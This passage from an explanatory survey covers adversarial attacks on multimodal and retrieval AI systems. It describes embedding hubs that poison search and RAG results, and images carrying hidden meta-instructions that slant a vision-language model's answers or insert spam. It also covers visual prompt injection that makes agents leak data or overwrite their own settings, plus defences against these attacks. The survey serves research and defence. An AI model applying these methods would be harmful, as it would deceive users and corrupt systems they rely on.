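The attacker also needs sample queries that resemble what people will type. Hubs built from captions for short videos ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs built from captions for sounds and 4.8% for hubs built from descriptions of birds. Cluster-based hubs ranked first for at least 71.6% with all three substitutes, but the researchers had helped define the clusters using the MS COCO captions, which a real attacker would not have.

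The team's closest test to a deployed product used an image-search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database (software for storing and searching embeddings). They loaded it with the bird photographs and attacked it with hubs made on OpenCLIP's ViT model. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. This shows that the attack can work on software the attackers did not write, but it is not evidence of a flaw specific to Pinecone. The test covered image-to-image search, the setting where hubs are weakest.

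### Hubs made of text

Gradient descent changes an image in small steps, but text is made of discrete words, so the method does not carry over directly. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) instead builds a passage word by word. At each step a language model generates candidates for the next word, and the program keeps those that score best on both readability and similarity to the target queries. The program needs the encoder's outputs but not its internals.

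They targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. For each of ten trigger words, they sorted the queries containing the word into a few clusters and wrote one document per cluster. With an encoder called Contriever, one of these documents ranked first for 18.4% of test queries and in the top ten for 60.8%. With GTE-Qwen, a stronger encoder, the figures were 7.0% and 41.0%. In another test, they added short passages to existing misinformation articles, which raised the share of related queries that returned the article in Contriever's top ten from 8.5% to 39.0%.

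These rates are much lower than those for images, but the documents have to read like language, which makes them hard to filter. A readability check strict enough to catch 80% of them would also have rejected 63.3% of legitimate documents. Documents made for one encoder work poorly on others, which the researchers suggest could be the basis for a defence.

A single text can match far more images if it doesn't have to be readable. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) calculated the centre of a set of image vectors, trained a model to turn vectors back into text, and swapped words one at a time to bring the text closer to the centre. For one OpenAI model, this produced a nonsense string starting with "today color photo". Across ten CLIP-type models, such texts scored higher than a human-written caption for 52% to 90% of MS COCO images. The 90% result, for an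 Apple model, fell to 41% on images from another dataset, so part of the effect was specific to MS COCO.

With this one text added to a collection of captions, the Apple model ranked a correct caption first for 41.1% of image queries, down from 70.4%. In a check on an OpenAI model, adding a random caption instead made no difference. As the search went on, the text's vector left the region of the other texts and moved towards the middle of the image vectors, which supports the modality-gap explanation.

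In *260624_NLP-colloquium*, a talk about this research, Deguchi (2026) advises companies not to publish the models behind their services, because an attacker who cannot compute embeddings cannot run the search. The advice makes sense for a company with its own encoder but does not help the many that, as Zhang and his co-authors point out, build on public ones.

### Finding hubs by counting

A hub has to come up in many searches, so defenders can look for items that do. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed mainly at Cisco, that runs a large set of sample queries and flags items that come up unusually often or across unusually many topics. The tests included hubs built with Zhang's method. The scanner found 90% of the hubs when it could flag 0.2% of the collection, and all of them at 0.4%. Query-bank normalisation had failed against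 targeted hubs, but scanning one topic at a time caught every targeted hub that the overall scan had missed. In a collection of a million items, though, flagging 0.2% would leave someone with 2,000 items to check.

Li and colleagues found that the choice of sample queries matters a great deal in text databases. Their attack writes vectors into the database without altering any document. They divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and placed malicious vectors at the centre of each. In one collection, 94.4% of queries then returned at least one malicious item in the first ten results. This took far more than a single hub, as malicious vectors made up 1% of the database, or about 90,000 for a collection of 9 million documents.

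When Li and colleagues used stored documents as sample queries and removed the items that came up too often, malicious items fell from 77.0% to 7.1% of top-ten results. They then built the attack from public search queries instead of the stored documents. Malicious items now made up 93.4% of top-ten results, and the same defence lowered that only to 91.9%. The user queries lay in a different region from the documents, so the sample queries were not close enough to the malicious vectors to detect them. The gap between queries and stored items is even wider in text-to-image search, so a scanner that takes its sample queries only from the images could miss a hub that dominates text searches. Cisco's scanner can include real user queries if a company has them.

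## How hidden meta-instructions in images slant a model's answers

Hubs and illusions change what a system retrieves or recognises. A visual language model (VLM) also explains pictures to people, so someone who can alter a picture may be able to influence the explanation. *Soft Prompts Go Hard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2024) first demonstrated this on two models and five images. The 2025 version, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, added a third model and ten more images.

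In their main example, a user shows a stock chart to LLaVA, an open VLM, and asks how the sharp drop at the end could affect investor confidence. With the original chart, the model answers that the drop could worry investors and reduce investment. When the chart is altered to carry the hidden instruction "Talk with a positive spin", the model answers that the drop could be a chance to buy at a lower price. Other altered versions lead it to praise Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme that collapsed in 2018, or to send the user to the attacker's web address. Every answer discusses the falling price, so a user who sees only one of them has little reason to suspect the picture.

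Zhang and colleagues call the hidden instruction a meta-instruction because it sets the slant, style or added content of answers without fixing their wording. When a user asks question p about image x, the model's answer y must satisfy the attacker's aim z, written α(y, z) = 1, and still be a suitable answer to p about x, written β(p, x, y) = 1, for the attack to succeed.

The researchers are concerned that hidden instructions could spread spin, misinformation and spam through search engines, news summarisers and personal assistants that process other people's pictures. In one example, a model describes the armed men in a photograph as freedom fighters or as terrorists, depending on the hidden instruction. In another, it praises or dismisses a research paper after seeing a diagram from it. The researchers did not test whether people find such answers persuasive.

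### How a picture becomes a soft prompt

A soft prompt is a vector that steers a language model when placed among its inputs. Brian Lester and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 as an efficient way to adapt a model. Developers can adjust a vector in tiny steps until the model behaves as they want, which they can't do with a written instruction because it consists of separate words. Outsiders normally can't use soft prompts, because chatbots accept text and images but not vectors. But a VLM converts images into vectors for its language model, so an attacker can change those vectors by changing the pixels.

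For each image, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions that a user might ask, then answer them with the chosen slant. They repeated this until an automatic check found the slant in at least 80% of the answers. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to make the altered image and kept the rest for testing. Projected gradient descent then looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(θ(pᵢ, x + δ), yᵢ), with no single value changing by more than ε

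Here θ is the VLM, pᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its slanted answer. The loss L is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. Because no single reply fits all the questions, the perturbation has to make the model answer each one with the slant that the answers share. ε was usually 32/255, twice the limit for hubs, and each image took one to three and a half hours to make.

The spam and web-address aims were simpler because the researchers asked for every training answer to end with the same sentence. Those images had to make the model give a relevant answer and then add that sentence, which is less subtle than changing the tone of the whole answer.

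### How earlier attacks differed

Jailbreak images by Qi and colleagues push a model towards a fixed collection of harmful texts. When Zhang and his co-authors tried that method with the same perturbation limit, ε, ChatGPT rated none of the answers as relevant to the picture. Keeping the perturbation small is therefore not enough to preserve the image's meaning for the model. The answers used to train the perturbation also matter.

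Bagdasaryan, Hsieh, Nassi and Shmatikov had already injected instructions through images in 2023. Their images made a model output a fixed sentence containing an instruction, which the model followed once its output became part of the conversation. But the user could read the instruction in the first answer. Others had hidden faint text in pictures, but this did not work on the models in Zhang's experiments, which could not read even black text on a white background.

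The closest precedent is *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey, Ong, Russell and Emmons. One of its methods makes the model output a fixed text. Another trains an image to make the model respond as it would to the attacker's written prompt, which can produce relevant but false statements about the picture. This second method can only reproduce the model's response to that prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their images to produce answers taken from ChatGPT, so the images could cause behaviour that a written prompt did not.

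The aims come from model spinning, an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in which an attacker retrains a language model to slant its output whenever the input contains certain words. An attacker using meta-instructions needs no access to the victim's copy of the model, but can affect only conversations that include the altered image.

### What the altered images achieved

The published experiments tested hidden instructions with twelve different aims, using 15 photographs, 100 questions about each, and three open models: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Automatic classifiers scored sentiment, formality and language, and ChatGPT judged political bias and spam. The researchers compared the altered images with unaltered images accompanied by either no instruction or a written one. A real attacker could not add the written instruction, but it helps show how strong the hidden one is.

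Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that met the aim with no instruction, with a written instruction and with an altered image, in that order:

| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative sentiment | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
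| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Spam | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's web address | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

Zhang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that all twelve hidden instructions did about as well as written ones. The instruction for negative sentiment raised the share of negative answers only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP the share fell below the rate for unaltered images. The results for English and formal language are almost no evidence of success, because at least 94% of answers met those aims before any attack.

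Surprisingly, altered images sometimes worked better than written instructions. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time when given an altered image, but only 1% of the time when told to. MiniGPT-4 refused a written request to talk like Harry Potter, but described an altered picture of a lake as "Hogwarts lake". The authors conjecture that instruction tuning, the training that taught these models to describe images on request, suppressed some abilities of the underlying language models, and that the altered images recover those abilities.

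The results fit the conjecture but do not test it, because the researchers did not compare the models before and after instruction tuning. The comparison between images and written instructions also favours the images, because they optimised each image for 2,000 steps using dozens of sample answers, whereas the written instruction was a single unoptimised sentence. LLaVA could evidently produce some Spanish, and a better-worded request might have worked too.

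### Whether the answers still fit the picture

On average, ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the picture and the question, so the share that met both of the attack's conditions cannot be much lower than the success rates above. But the researchers only asked ChatGPT whether an answer was relevant to the picture's labelled subject and addressed the question, so an answer with the details wrong could pass. A relevant answer can also be implausible. With a hidden Democratic bias, LLaVA said that the red of an apple represents "the redistribution of wealth", which would make many users suspicious.

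The embedding results are less reassuring. In MiniGPT-4, the embeddings of an altered image and its original had an average similarity of 0.580, only slightly above the 0.535 between unrelated images. Ordinary edits such as blurring, flipping or compression left a similarity of 0.685. The margin over unrelated images was wider for LLaVA (0.335 against 0.230) and InstructBLIP (0.269 against 0.181). The perturbation probably destroys much of what the encoder normally captures but leaves enough for the model to stay on the subject.

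Making the change harder to see weakens the attack. On MiniGPT-4, halving ε to 16/255 lowered the rate of positive answers from 44% to 26%, while the rate for unaltered images was 18%.

### Moving to a model the attacker has not seen

The researchers also made images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on five other models. On LLaVA, the share of positive answers rose from 13% to 47%. On GPT-4o, the only closed commercial model in the test, that share fell from 28% to 23%, and negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but making answers more neutral is of little use to a propagandist.

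Even the success rates on open models are best cases, because the researchers tried ten versions of each image, saved during training, and reported the best. A real attacker could make that choice only by seeing the victim model's answers. The selection may also explain why images made on MiniGPT-4 produced negative answers from InstructBLIP 42% of the time, while images made for InstructBLIP did so only 18% of the time.

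Later work on steering images found the same limit. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a behaviour by adding a steering vector to a model's internal activations. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) optimised images to produce roughly the same activations. They then gave the model pairs of possible responses and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the probability went to the one showing the behaviour. For refusing requests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.3 normally, 83.1 with one image and 41.7 with another. Idefics2, which has a different design, scored 52.0 normally, 94.0 with one image and 23.1 with another. Images could also make both models much less sycophantic, or inclined to agree with a user who is wrong, but hardly any more so.

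These images left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, which suggests that they changed the chosen behaviour without harming the model's general performance. But VISOR's images need not look like ordinary photographs, so they are better evidence that images can steer a model than that they can do so unnoticed. In a follow-up paper, *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) made single images that steered both models, but the images worked only weakly on models not used in training.

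### Defences and their cost

On MiniGPT-4, JPEG compression lowered the rate of positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered images. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to rebuild the image, also lowered it to 23%. With visible patches, the rate was 52% after compression but 25% after DiffPure. Visible patches lack the stealth the attack was meant to have, and the authors leave a hidden version that survives these defences to future work.

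Zhang and colleagues also write that adding Gaussian noise blocks the attack about as well as JPEG does, but their published table contradicts this. With noise, positive answers rose to 66% and negative ones barely changed, from 33% to 32%. Unless they correct the table, there is no good reason to count noise as a defence.

The consistency check used against illusions compares an image's embedding with those of slightly edited copies. It worked better at detecting hidden meta-instructions in MiniGPT-4 than in LLaVA. In MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for normal images and 0.605 for images with hidden meta-instructions. In LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the ranges overlapped.

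The authors complain that "implementors of LLMs have not been interested in adversarial robustness", apart from some work on jailbreaking and prompt injection. They think one reason is that robustness lowers normal accuracy, a loss they had also expected from robust encoders.

Later measurements show how much a defence can reduce a model's usefulness. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, reran the spam and web-address attacks on four open models, including three newer than those in the original tests. When the attacker had full access to the model and no defence was in place, the attacks succeeded 87% to 99% of the time on average. DiffPure stopped all of them, but it also erased fine print, and Qwen2-VL's score on ordinary questions about charts fell from 84% to 18%.

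The spam attack on LLaVA succeeded 96% of the time in the rerun, 33% in Zhang's published paper and 91% in the 2024 preprint. These differences suggest that success depends heavily on the set-up, and that the published figures may understate what an attacker with full access can do.

AVERT, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, tries to avoid DiffPure's drawback by intervening only when an answer looks suspicious. The model first answers normally. AVERT then removes the most unusual directions from the image's internal vectors and checks whether the answer becomes far less probable. It also checks whether the answer would be just as probable after an unrelated question, such as one about the capital of France. If either check flags the answer, the model answers again without the unusual directions. With AVERT, the success rate of the spam and web-address images fell below 1% on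 every model, and the models kept at least 96% of their normal performance.

The defence roughly doubles the running time and needs access to the model's internals. In tests with other image attacks, attackers who knew how it worked still succeeded up to 26% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on hidden instructions that change only sentiment or political slant. These may be harder to catch because they add no sentence for the defence to remove.

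### Current models and agents

The models in Zhang's experiments are now several generations old, and newer studies define "success" in quite different ways. It is much easier to build an attack that confuses a model than one that makes it deliver a message. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tested another kind of perturbation on four open models. It changed 66% of the answers, but the attacker's content appeared in fewer than 1%, and word for word in only two of 6,615.

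Hidden perturbations have worked poorly against leading commercial models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried to make GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reveal private data or issue one exact command to a software tool when a user asked an ordinary question about a document. Perturbations made on other models had a success rate of at most 10%, and usually zero, even with no limit on how much the pixels could change.

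Visible text was far more effective. The researchers added a short line of text to the image and refined that text by querying the model repeatedly. It extracted private data in 90% to 99% of cases and triggered the exact command in 47% to 85%. Newer models can read text in pictures, which MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA could not, so attackers have a simpler method than a hidden perturbation.

Chen and colleagues list self-interpreting images among the methods that do not work against leading closed models, but they did not rerun them. Producing an exact command is also harder than shifting the tone of an answer. Their results make it unlikely that a hidden perturbation could precisely control a current commercial model, but leave open whether a perturbation could slant its answers.

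Zhang and his co-authors also left open whether an altered image could influence an agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing answers. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed optimised image patches on web pages and tested them with five open models. In their tests, the effects could carry through from the model's output to real actions on a computer. In a simulation of OpenClaw, an agent connected to a chat channel, Chen's group tried to make GPT-5.5 overwrite the agent's own settings. Text messages alone never succeeded, but a message combined with an image succeeded 90% of the time.

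Attacks on agents may not need hidden changes. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Utah used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired, and adapted them to each defence. The pop-ups led defended agents to complete a harmful action about 92% of the time. A person looking at the screen could see the pop-ups, but people often use agents so that they don't have to watch the screen.
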